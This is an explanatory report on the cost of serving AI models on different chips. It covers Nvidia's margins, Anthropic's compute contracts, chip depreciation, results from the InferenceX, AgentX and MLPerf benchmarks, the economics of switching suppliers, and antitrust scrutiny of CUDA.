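Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 gave a gross margin of 75%, which means Nvidia spent $25 on production for every $100 of sales. With a margin that large, rivals can compete on price even if their chips are no better. If the chip makes up 60% of a server's hourly cost, a rival with the same production cost and a 50% margin could sell its chip at half the price, lowering the hourly cost by 30%. Google and Amazon can cut prices further because they rent out their own chips and can take their profit on the cloud service. But they also pay partners such as Broadcom, which earn margins of their own.

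Google's income from TPUs is hard to isolate. *Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' SEC filings for 2026 and found that Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to "a private company" and never names Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum spending on Google's cloud comes to about $16.5 billion a year, or 4% of Alphabet's revenue. That includes services other than TPUs, so the TPU part could be smaller.

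Smaller suppliers reveal more because the contracts matter more to them. Akamai, which runs a network that speeds up websites, disclosed a seven-year Anthropic contract worth about $11.6 billion, or an average of 39% of Akamai's revenue per year. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention the contract. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion in third-quarter revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is close to Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute, but neither company has said that the two figures cover the same payments.

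OpenAI has no public filings, so its commitments are known only through its suppliers. AIStockWire puts the commitments' face value at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The same method gives $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $730.4 billion it must pay.

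### How long a chip stays useful

Companies that own data centres usually assume that a chip will work for five or six years. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta uses five and a half. Critics think chips last between one and three years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips have a product cycle of two to three years, and that cloud companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost over a longer period.

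The table shows how the dispute affects the cost of using the eight-chip, $500,000 server. It assumes that power, building and upkeep cost $4 an hour, and that there is no interest or resale value. The last column applies the result to the worked example of a 70 GB model with 64 users, at full load.

| Assumed life | Purchase cost per hour | Total cost per chip-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
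| 1 year | $57.08 | $7.63 | $2.34 |
| 2 years | $28.54 | $4.07 | $1.25 |
| 3 years | $19.03 | $2.88 | $0.88 |
| 5 years | $11.42 | $1.93 | $0.59 |
| 6 years | $9.51 | $1.69 | $0.52 |

If one buyer expects to use a chip for three years and another expects to use it for six, their estimates of its cost per token will differ by 70%. That is more than the difference in cost per token between many of the chips they might be comparing.

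The two sides partly mean different things by "useful". Chips rarely wear out in three years, so the question is whether an old one still earns more than it costs to run. Nvidia has pointed out that customers still use A100s from 2020 heavily, and the H100, from 2022, rented for about $2.74 an hour in October 2026, several times its running cost. On that evidence, a one-year life is too short. But when electricity or space is scarce, an owner may retire an old chip that still makes money, because a newer one could produce more tokens with the same electricity or space.

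A six-year accounting life can also understate a chip's current cost, even if the chip does last six years. If the server runs for six years but its rent falls by 30% each year, the owner needs about $19.40 an hour in the first year to recover its price, nearly the same as for a server with a flat rent that lasts three years. Rents for older chips rose in 2026, but they could fall like this if the supply of new chips catches up with demand.

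A lease moves the risk of obsolescence to the customer. Anthropic's leases run for five years and total $125.2 billion. If the payments are even and newer chips make the leased ones uneconomic after three years, Anthropic will still owe about $50 billion for the last two years.

### Why fixed contracts reward movable work

A firm that has committed money to several suppliers can save by moving work between their chips. Suppose it has committed to 100 units of TPU capacity and 100 units of Nvidia capacity a month, at $1 per unit. One product runs only on TPUs and needs 120 units this month, while another runs only on Nvidia chips and needs 70. The firm must buy 20 more units of TPU capacity at short notice, at a 50% premium, while 30 units of Nvidia capacity sit idle. It pays $230 for 190 units of work. If the TPU product could also run on Nvidia chips, the firm could use the idle capacity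 and pay $200, or 13% less.

The 30 idle units only have to do 20 units of moved work, so the firm still avoids the short-term purchase even if the Nvidia version is a third less efficient than the original. Using the idle capacity costs nothing extra because the firm has to pay for it under the contract either way.

Contracts with spending minimums also remove the savings from leaving a supplier. If a TPU produced tokens 30% more cheaply than Trainium, Anthropic would save nothing by moving work off Amazon's chips while its spending there was at or below the minimum, because it would owe Amazon the difference. A cheaper chip saves money mainly on growth above the minimums and on work covered by contracts that are close to ending.

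At full delivery, the SpaceXAI contract costs Anthropic about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as its whole compute bill in the third quarter. SpaceX can also end the contract. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the right to give notice begins about nine months before Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of the conditional capacity meant for later years. Much of Anthropic's other long-term capacity is with Google and Amazon, so replacing the SpaceXAI chips could mean moving Nvidia workloads to TPUs or Trainium. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, an effort it described as "years of significant investment", according to Forlini.

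### Why accounts do not give the cost per token on each chip

Calculating the cost per token on a TPU and on an Nvidia GPU requires the spending on each type of chip and the number of tokens each produced. Anthropic reports a single figure for all compute and infrastructure, and it blacked out the prices per group of chips in the contracts it published. Revenue can't substitute for a token count, because the number of tokens sold per dollar varies by model and discount.

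The accounts could make Nvidia's chips look more expensive per token than they are. If Bloomberg is right about Customer B, most of the costly short-term compute in the third quarter ran on Nvidia chips, while the cheaper long-term contracts include Google's and Amazon's. But Anthropic paid extra for capacity at short notice, and it might have paid a similar premium for TPUs on the same terms. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and may price their capacity with that in mind. Amazon values its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it.

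## Benchmarks: the same model on different chips

Company accounts don't show which chip produces the cheapest tokens. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's systems have "the best performance per TCO in the world, bar none". He complained that neither Google's TPU nor Amazon's Trainium would appear on InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX) or MLPerf, two public benchmarks that run the same AI models on different makers' chips and could prove him wrong.

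Patel objected that rivals can undercut Nvidia because its margin is about 70%. Huang replied that cloud companies save little by building their own chips, because the firms that help them take a margin of about 65%. If two chips cost the same to make, the one sold at a 65% margin is about 14% cheaper than the one sold at 70% (2.86 times the production cost instead of 3.33). This comparison leaves out how many tokens each chip produces, which a benchmark can measure.

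Huang was mostly right about who takes part in benchmarks. Google stayed out of the MLPerf Inference round of that April, as taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, but MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* shows that it had entered a March demonstration of a newer MLPerf test. When SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX, it promised TPU and Trainium results within two months. The second version, presented in *InferenceX v2* in February (Dylan Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), still compared only Nvidia's chips with AMD's.

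### How InferenceX turns speed into cost

Every combination of chip, serving engine, model and number format on InferenceX has its own script in a public code repository. An automated service runs the script on the real chip and publishes the full log, and each point on the site's charts links to the run that produced it. Anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test. The tests ran every night until there were too many combinations, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. A test now runs again only when part of its configuration changes, such as the version of the serving engine.

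Each run measures one level of load, and the best points together form the chip's curve of throughput against interactivity. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a roughly tenfold increase in speed for each user, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's output about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token by dividing a chip's estimated hourly cost by its measured throughput. A chip that handles 9,364 tokens per second processes 33.7 million an hour, so at $1.03 an hour, a million tokens cost about 3 cents. That is far below any listed price, partly because the count includes input tokens, and the most common test uses 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. The figure also assumes that the load never drops.

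### Replaying the work of coding agents

Tests that use random prompts of fixed length give a system nothing to reuse, so they don't measure prompt caching, which coding agents depend on. In August, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced a test for coding-agent traffic in *AgentX*. They recorded 393 sessions of SemiAnalysis staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and spent more than $3 million on the dataset. They replaced the private text with synthetic text but kept each session's structure, including the length of every request, the overlap between requests, the pauses, and the points where an agent starts subagents.

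The load is the number of sessions in progress, and each session follows its recorded timing. To keep comparisons fair, a valid run must last at least 15 minutes, and the model must generate exactly as many tokens as in the recording. Each session starts with a unique marker so that it can't reuse another session's cache, which would make the results look better than they should.

In the runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Nearly all the input comes from the cache, so the price per token is very low. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts it at 1.1 cents per million tokens on Nvidia's B300, at 50 tokens per second for each user. At that rate, a median request costs about a tenth of a cent.

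According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, AgentX measures the serving system, not whether an agent fixed the bug. A broken system can still be fast. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that put parts of the KV cache in the wrong place when prefill and decode ran on separate chips. In a test with prompts of 127,500 tokens, the model found 2 of 128 planted facts before the repair and all 128 after it. A test of speed alone would have rated the faulty version highly, so InferenceX runs separate accuracy checks. AgentX's sessions come from a single firm of chip analysts, and other companies' agents may pause, branch and reuse text differently.

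### Google's reply in September

The TPU reached InferenceX five months after Huang's interview. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared TPUv7 (Ironwood), the generation before the 8t and 8i, with Nvidia's B200 and B300, two Blackwell chips. The tests ran Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. All three chips used FP8 and did prefill and decode together, without speculative decoding.

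| Measure | TPUv7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 tokens per second per user: tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| At the same load: average wait for the first token | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| At 100 tokens per second per user: cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| At a median response time of 20 seconds: cost per million tokens | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

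The TPU's headline lead of "up to 50%" in performance per dollar was over the B200 at the slowest, fullest setting, where its lead over the B300 was 96%. The TPU was only 5% faster there, so nearly all of its advantage came from a lower hourly cost. Its users also waited longest for their first token. At 100 tokens per second, the TPU produced 23% more tokens per dollar than the B200. At a 20-second response time its lead was 8%, and at around 30 seconds the B200 was ahead.

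The hourly costs therefore matter as much as the measured speeds, and they are estimates. SemiAnalysis puts Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. Customers pay more because Google adds a margin. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* reports a 50.4% lead over the B200 at the customer's cost and a 76.7% lead at Google's, which implies that a customer pays about $1.21 an hour. The same arithmetic gives about $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

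The TPU's lead over the B200 at 100 tokens per second would disappear if the TPU actually cost the customer $1.48 an hour. At the 20-second response time, it would disappear at $1.31. Errors of that size are quite possible, since two measures of the rent for the much more widely traded H100 differed by 29% in October. The estimates also apply to a very large buyer that owns its chips. A smaller firm would need to compare Google's rental quote with the market rent for B200s, which was an implied $9.52 an hour in November.

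The comparison at equal settings also left out techniques that large operators use every day. Ibarra and colleagues ran a second comparison against the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, this time with disaggregated serving on the Nvidia side. Google had long served its own Gemini models that way but had not yet finished the software for outside customers. The Nvidia rack led by about 30% per dollar at medium response times and was roughly level with the TPU at the shortest and longest.

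### Four models in November

Two months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported AgentX results for TPUv7 on four open-weight models. By then, disaggregated serving worked on the TPU too.

| Model | Number format on the TPU | TPUv7's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8, at 60 to 300 tokens per second per user; behind Nvidia in NVFP4 |
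| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | FP8 | Ahead of the GB300 in FP8 at every speed; level with the GB300 in 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 4-bit weights (MXFP4) | 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; close to the GB300 NVL72 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 4-bit weights (NVFP4) | Close to Nvidia's, although Meta designed the model for GPUs |

In some of these benchmarks, the number format determines which chip produces cheaper tokens. TPUv7 lacks native 4-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, while Blackwell chips have it. On GLM-5.2, the TPU was cheaper when both chips ran FP8, but Nvidia's chip was cheaper when it ran NVFP4 instead, with some loss of accuracy. A firm should compare the cheapest setting on each chip if it has tested the 4-bit model and is satisfied with its answers, or compare both chips at FP8 if it insists on that quality.

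The same problem affects comparisons between Nvidia's own chips. On Qwen3.5, the B300 in 4 bits gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100, but SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* warns that this figure mixes four years of hardware progress with a change of number format.

Nvidia responded quickly to the first TPU result on AgentX, in which TPUv7 in FP8 was ahead of the GB300 in 4 bits on Qwen3.5. According to Shan and colleagues, the company had engineers and groups of AI agents in the United States and China working late into the night and at weekends. After Nvidia's first counter-submission, the TPU still gave 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar across most of the curve, based on the cost to a customer. Shan and colleagues also describe the two as level on this model, so later tuning may have closed much of the gap. They expect that Nvidia could regain a slight lead by using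 4 bits against the TPU's FP8, but that for certain models it could not if both chips used FP8.

With Amazon's Trainium3 result, both of the absent rivals Huang named had published results by December, and both had beaten Blackwell systems on some models. Results for Nvidia's newer Rubin had also appeared on InferenceX.

### The same chips with new software

Software updates have changed some of the rankings on InferenceX. Until August 21, AMD's MI355X running SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM on DeepSeek V4 Pro in performance per dollar over a whole response. Then Nvidia and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, improved vLLM, and the B200 pulled ahead. SemiAnalysis's later cost page shows the MI355X costing 138% more than the B200 at 50 tokens per second per user, although that speed excludes the wait for the first token.

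On Kimi K3, by contrast, the MI355X easily beat the B200 until shortly before the August tests. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and does not fit on one eight-chip B200 server, so vLLM had to split its layers between servers. At the time, vLLM could not combine that split with speculative decoding.

The cost comparison for GLM 5.3 depends heavily on the serving engine. With SGLang on both sides, AMD cost up to five times as much per token as Nvidia at 150 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calculates that Nvidia would still be cheaper if AMD gave its chips away. At a fivefold gap, that holds as long as the chip makes up less than 80% of the hourly cost, because the buyer still has to pay for power, buildings and the network. But with ATOM, AMD's own engine, the same AMD chip beat the GB300 rack per dollar over part of the range. Quilici and colleagues doubt that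 this helps many buyers, because ATOM lacks many features and most AI labs do not want to run it in production.

Quilici and colleagues and Ibarra and colleagues list dozens of such improvements, all on existing chips. These are among the larger ones:

| Change in software | Engine or chip | Effect on throughput | Effect on the wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing rounds of decode between long prefills | SGLang | +141% | Median rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds |
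| Passing long prompts through groups of layers in stages | ATOM on AMD chips | Doubled | Median fell from 28.6 to 8.7 seconds |
| Moving KV caches to the host computer's memory instead of recomputing them | vLLM | +82% | |
| Compiling one kernel for all prompt lengths | SGLang | +27% | Average improved by 36% |
| Packing the KV cache more tightly | TPU | +16.5% | Median fell by 95% |

The gain in the first row is partly a trade-off, since users waited longer for an answer to begin. Gains from different rows cannot simply be multiplied, because each comes from a different model and load, and two changes may remove the same bottleneck.

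TileRT, an engine, makes a more radical change by compiling a whole model into one program that stays on the GPU, so the chip no longer pauses to start thousands of separate kernels. On GLM-5 in FP8, eight B200s running TileRT gave one user 340 tokens per second. The best result from an ordinary engine in that format was a third of that, on the newer B300. But TileRT serves only one request at a time on each decode server, and its throughput per chip is lower than that of a GB300 rack running at 154 tokens per second per user.

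A buyer who compares two chips on a given day is also comparing software at different stages of development. The TPU figures came from a stack that Google was still building in September, while Nvidia could use kernels developed over years. Several single software updates produced gains larger than 20% or 30%, so a gap of that size between chips is weak grounds for choosing a supplier for five years.

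### How MLPerf differs

MLPerf Inference is the older benchmark, and chip makers and their partners run it themselves. MLCommons sets the models and rules, and other participants review the submitted results before publication. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as open-source, peer-reviewed and neutral between architectures. MLCommons publishes a new round of results about every six months. The results include speeds and sometimes power, but no prices, so checking a claim about performance per dollar requires a cost estimate from another source.

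Participants also choose which tests to enter. Nvidia says it was the only company to submit results for every new model and scenario in the April round, v6.0. The news site The Decoder noted that each company highlighted the settings that suited it. Nvidia announced a 2.7x gain and AMD a 3.1x gain, but Nvidia's came from better software on the same chips and AMD's from a new generation of chip. In the same round, Red Hat's B200 system beat the best B300 entry by 50% on one model, even though the B300 is the stronger chip.

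The September round, v6.1, included the first entry from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 system, and a cluster of 512 AMD MI355Xs (Schilling, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). AMD's cluster came first on DeepSeek-R1 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026), but Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems had only 288 GPUs, so the ranking does not show which chip is faster. The GB300 led on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B among systems of 8 and of 72 chips, while AMD beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B. Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300. Software alone had raised Nvidia's results by up to 1.6 times since April.

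MLCommons opened a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, to test a model through its API, as a customer would use it. Companies can submit at any time instead of waiting for a round, according to MLCommons (2026). Version 1.0, from November, replays coding sessions and office tasks in which the typical conversation grows from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000 by the 300th response. It checks the model's tool calls against reference answers while the clock runs, and a separate test measures whether the model can still solve programming tasks. NVIDIA (2026) reported these results for Kimi K3:

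| | GB300, 48 chips | Vera Rubin, 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per user, counting the wait for the first token | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Wait for the first token, slowest 10% of requests | over 2.3 s | over 4.7 s |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

MLCommons had verified the GB300 figures but was still reviewing the Rubin ones. Nvidia advertises the gain in the last row, which is more than ten times. The gain per chip is larger, at 28 times, because a Rubin chip draws more power. Both ratios depend on the chosen speed. At 50 tokens per second, the GB300 system could serve only one request per chip and left most of its arithmetic capacity unused, while the Rubin system served 32. Across the three models Nvidia entered, the gain per kilowatt was between 5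 and 10 times.

Rubin's lead over the GB300 varies widely across the three benchmarks. Rubin is about twice as fast on MLPerf Inference and over ten times better per kilowatt on Endpoints. In its preview of AgentX, NVIDIA reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt. Long conversations and very large models strain the older system most, so a buyer whose users send short prompts to a small model should expect a gain closer to the twofold one on MLPerf Inference. The gap will also change with software. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, promises that further tuning will raise Rubin's performance on systems that customers have already bought.

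### Who tunes the entries and who publishes them

Specialists produce most of the best results on both kinds of benchmark. Engineers spent hundreds of hours getting Qwen3.5 to run well on TPUv7. On AgentX, Inferact submitted the TPU's Kimi K3 result, and RadixArk, the company behind SGLang, submitted the one for Muse Spark Open. A small firm that installs an engine without changing it may get much lower performance. Ibarra and colleagues say it makes sense for Google to begin with models whose dimensions fit the TPU's large multiplier grid, because other models need new kernels before the TPU can even match a GPU on them. The models tested first are therefore likely to favor the TPU.

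InferenceX limits this problem by mostly following the public recipes of vLLM and SGLang, so that customers can use the same settings. The September TPU results were an exception that outsiders could not yet repeat, because Google's new software was still in private testing and SemiAnalysis ran it from its own copy of the benchmark. Other chip vendors are also involved. AMD supplied chips for the first version, and Nvidia maintains AIPerf, the open-source program that generates the load for AgentX.

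All these tests use open-weight models, because nobody outside Google, OpenAI or Anthropic can install Gemini, GPT or Claude on a rented chip. The tests therefore miss most of the benefit of designing chips and models together, so a TPU may serve Gemini far more cheaply than a comparison on Qwen3.5 would suggest.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of chip shipments to institutional investors and advertises them in the articles that announce the benchmark results. A surprising result for the TPU or AMD attracts readers and helps sell its data, so it has a reason to dramatise the contest. It has no obvious reason to favour one maker, and it has published results that embarrassed Nvidia, AMD and Google in turn. Readers can inspect the speed measurements, but the hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's own pricing surveys and cost model. Readers can replace those costs with their own on the InferenceX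 site, so a buyer with a private quote for each chip can recalculate every comparison.

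## Theory: when changing chips saves money

If another maker's chip produces tokens 20% more cheaply, a buyer must still pay for the move before saving anything. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economics of such switching costs. Incompatible products lock customers into early choices, so a customer may stay with a supplier after a rival has become more efficient. That gives the supplier power over the price. Suppliers expect this, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and low opening prices.

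Nvidia's CUDA fits part of this pattern. Developers can download it for free, as the Dutch research group SOMO points out, and Nvidia makes its money by selling the only chips that run it.

Farrell and Klemperer also cover network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The OECD's background paper *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) applies the idea to software like CUDA. Each developer who adopts it adds tools that make it more useful to the next one. A firm can port its own code, but it cannot make other developers switch. According to the OECD, this is why challengers often back open-source software, which lets several of them share the cost of catching up.

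### What a move costs

The most visible cost of changing chips is the porting work, which requires spending on engineers' wages and test machines. A buyer that owns its data centre may also have to change the firmware, cooling and power supply, which the OECD warns can be prohibitively expensive for large installations. Cloud companies handle those changes for buyers that rent chips.

Switching chips saves less if the ported software runs below its tuned speed. Suppose a rival chip would cut the cost of a token by 40% with perfectly tuned software. If the buyer's port reaches 75% of the tuned speed, each token costs 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80 of the old cost, and the saving shrinks to 20%. At 60% of the tuned speed, the saving is zero. Controlled porting tests measure this loss in practice.

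Delay costs money because the buyer keeps paying the old price until the new system is ready. It costs more if rent on the new chips starts before the software works.

A firm that keeps its old chips alongside the new ones must also pay to maintain a second software stack. Its engineers have to test each new model, engine release and number format on both stacks and fix whatever breaks.

### The sum

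These costs fit into one line of arithmetic:

net gain = S × s × (T − d) − F − m × T

S is the yearly spending on the work that would move, and s is the share of that spending the new chip saves, after accounting for any lost performance. T is the number of years from the start of the port until the firm stops using the new chips, and d is the number of those years that pass before the new chips take over. F is the cost of porting, and m is the yearly cost of maintaining the second stack.

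In an illustrative example, changing chips cuts a firm's yearly bill by 20%, starting after half a year. Porting costs $10 million, enough to pay 20 engineers $500,000 each for a year, and upkeep costs $5 million a year, so the firm spends $25 million over three years. In that time it saves 20% of its yearly bill for two and a half years, which adds up to half of one year's bill. It therefore breaks even at a bill of $50 million a year.

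| Yearly spending | Savings over three years | Net gain | Smallest saving that would pay for the move | Cost of each month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2.5 million | −$22.5 million | none would | $0.08 million |
| $50 million | $25 million | 0 | 20% | $0.8 million |
| $200 million | $100 million | $75 million | 5% | $3.3 million |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $475 million | 1% | $17 million |

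The firm in the first row would lose money by switching even if the rival's chips were free. It would save $12.5 million over two and a half years, but the move would cost $25 million.

The general formula for the break-even bill is (F + m × T) ÷ (s × (T − d)). Because a firm pays for the port before the savings begin, discounting future cash flows at 10% a year raises the break-even bill from $50 million to about $55 million.

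### How an engineering cost became a financial one

The porting cost in this calculation does not depend on the size of the serving bill, but the savings do. When a company spends $5 million a year on serving, leaving Nvidia saves too little to justify the engineering work, so it is sensible to stay. At $1 billion a year, each year of delay costs the company $200 million in missed savings. This loss does not appear in its accounts, because they record only what the company actually spent.

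Firms pay for serving continually, and the largest bills have grown quickly. If Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was all compute, it was spending about $4.8 billion a year on serving customers, and a 20% saving would be worth $80 million a month. Anthropic would not get all of that saving, because it has committed to minimum levels of spending. Growth also helps smaller firms recover the cost of a move. If its serving bill doubles every year, a firm that spends only $19 million in the first year breaks even under the assumptions above.

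The price gaps between chip makers are also large enough to matter. Nvidia's margin leaves rivals room to undercut it, and benchmarks have shown differences of 20% to 30% in cost per token, sometimes in Nvidia's favor and sometimes in a rival's.

The OECD notes that chip designers typically release a new AI accelerator every one or two years. A firm could once treat a port as a one-time project, but now it has reason to reconsider whenever a maker releases a better chip. A short-lived lead leaves less time to recover the cost of porting. If the rival's 20% advantage lasts one year from the start of the port, a six-month delay uses up half of that year and raises the break-even bill to $150 million.

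For a large firm, delay costs far more than engineering. Six months of waiting costs the $1 billion firm $100 million, ten times the cost of the port, so it would save money even if it had to double the porting budget to finish one month sooner. AI tools that write kernels therefore help such a firm mostly by shortening the wait, and only a little by saving wages. The $5 million firm loses only about $83,000 for each month it waits, so it does better to wait for an open-source project such as vLLM to do the porting and then use the result.

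### What a seller can charge

The fourth column of the table also shows how much power the current supplier has over the price. The firm that spends $50 million will not switch to save less than 20%, so its supplier can charge $50 million for work that a rival would do for $40 million. The supplier can therefore charge up to 25% more than the rival, even if its chip is no better. It can charge the $1 billion firm only about 1% more.

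The seller therefore has the most power over small customers if it can charge each customer a different price. When every buyer pays the same price, the risk that large buyers will leave gives small ones some protection. Competition between the dozens of cloud companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips can lower their fees, but it gives customers limited protection because all of the companies have paid Nvidia's price for the chips.

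Nvidia's high margin is consistent with this theory, but it does not prove it. A company with the best product, or one that sells into a shortage, would also have a high margin.

### The value of being able to leave

A firm can gain from porting even a small share of its work, because its current supplier may cut prices to keep the rest. Suppose the $1 billion firm moves only a tenth of its work, $100 million a year, but still pays the full porting cost of $25 million. It saves $20 million a year on that work, or $50 million over two and a half years, for a net gain of $25 million. If its original supplier then cuts its price on the remaining $900 million by 5%, the firm saves another $45 million a year, or $112.5 million over the same period, more than four times the net gain from the move itself.

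A firm's threat to switch chips has to be believable, and a working port makes it believable. Before the port, the seller knows that the firm would have to spend $10 million and wait half a year to switch. Afterward, the firm would only have to pay for upkeep. The $50 million firm, which would not have switched for a saving of less than 20%, would now switch for any saving over 10%.

A firm that can run its models on two kinds of chip also gains when their relative prices vary. If a rival chip is 20% cheaper than Nvidia's in half of all years and 20% more expensive in the other half, a firm that rents by the year and can use either chip saves 20% half of the time, or 10% on average. That covers the cost of the port if the firm's bill is at least $100 million a year. A calculation based on average prices would reject the port, because the rival is no cheaper on average. Firms with long contracts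 gain much less, since they cannot drop one supplier when the other becomes cheaper.

There is little evidence that buyers use this bargaining power, but it fits the theory. In a 2025 note to the OECD, the French government wrote that the major digital companies negotiate preferential agreements with suppliers such as Nvidia because they buy in large quantities, and that these agreements get them chips even when supply is scarce. Most of these companies also design their own accelerators, which frees them from their suppliers' release schedules. The note has no figures for the discounts, so it is unclear how much of any discount comes from the buyers' ability to switch suppliers rather than the size of their orders.

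### What competition authorities have found about CUDA

*Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024), which France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, wrote after a public consultation, describes CUDA as the most widely used software of its kind. One respondent told the authority that the use of AMD's ROCm appeared to be "very marginal" in comparison, and expected the ties between hardware and software to lead to "mergers and inertia". The opinion lists dependence on CUDA among the concerns people raised, but calls it premature to draw firm conclusions about any company's market power.

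France's 2025 note to the OECD goes a little further than the opinion. The opinion quoted a respondent on the "fundamental interplay" between hardware and software, while the note states in the government's own words that the wide use of CUDA creates "a fundamental dependence" between them. The note cites no new measurements of what it costs a customer to leave CUDA.

The French authority also has a case against Nvidia, which began with a raid on the company's local offices in September 2023. In July 2026 the authority's head of investigations said the work was nearly finished, according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The case mainly concerns reliance on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. If the investigators find the case solid, they will send Nvidia a formal list of accusations, which it can contest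 before a separate panel decides. French law allows a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. The authority could also order Nvidia to change its conduct or accept binding promises instead.

The European Commission considered a narrower question in December 2024, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out GPUs among computing jobs. It found that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in the world market for data-centre GPUs, EU Reporter wrote, but concluded that the company had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs work badly with rival programs of this kind. The Commission was not deciding whether customers could move code written for CUDA, which lies a layer below this software, to other chips, though people sometimes cite the decision as a verdict on Nvidia's software in general.

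Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice was investigating whether Nvidia made it harder for buyers to switch to other suppliers and penalised those who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia told Fortune (2024) that it had not received a subpoena, that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in October 2026, when the department was also reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Hugging Face runs the main website from which developers download open-weight models. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The owner of such a site could make models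 easier to run on its own chips than on others, which would raise the cost of switching to another supplier.

By early December 2026, none of these authorities had announced that CUDA breaks competition law. High switching costs are not illegal in themselves, and the OECD says they need not result from illegal conduct. They can arise because a company built good tools early and many people used them. Nvidia's reply and the theory of lock-in both predict a large market share, so the best way to tell them apart is to look at buyers who already run several kinds of chip and can change cheaply. If they still choose Nvidia for new work at its usual prices, merit explains more of its position than CUDA does.

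### How well a buyer can know the inputs

The break-even bill depends much more on some inputs than on others. Each row below changes the example in one way.

| Change to the example | Break-even yearly spending |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| Saving of 10% instead of 20% | $100 million |
| Saving of 30% | $33 million |
| Chips in use for two years instead of three | $67 million |
| Delay of a year instead of six months | $62.5 million |
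| Porting costs twice as much | $70 million |
| Upkeep costs twice as much | $80 million |
| Porting costs a tenth as much | $32 million |
| Porting and upkeep both cost a tenth as much | $5 million |

The saving matters most and is the hardest to know in advance. Two measures of the rent for an H100 differed by 29% in October 2026. If a buyer expects a rival chip to cut its bill by 20%, but the chip's rent turns out to be 29% higher than estimated, the buyer pays about 3% more than before. The buyer also cannot know how fast its models will run on the new chip until engineers have done much of the porting. A pilot limits the risk, because if the buyer spends $1 million moving one model and it runs slower than expected, the buyer has lost a tenth of its porting budget.

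S should include only spending that the firm can still change, and a firm that owns its machines has already paid for them. The $500,000 server from the company accounts costs $15.42 an hour over five years, of which only $4 goes on power, building and upkeep. Replacing it early saves the $4 an hour and brings in the old machine's resale price. The calculation therefore applies mainly to an owner's next purchase.

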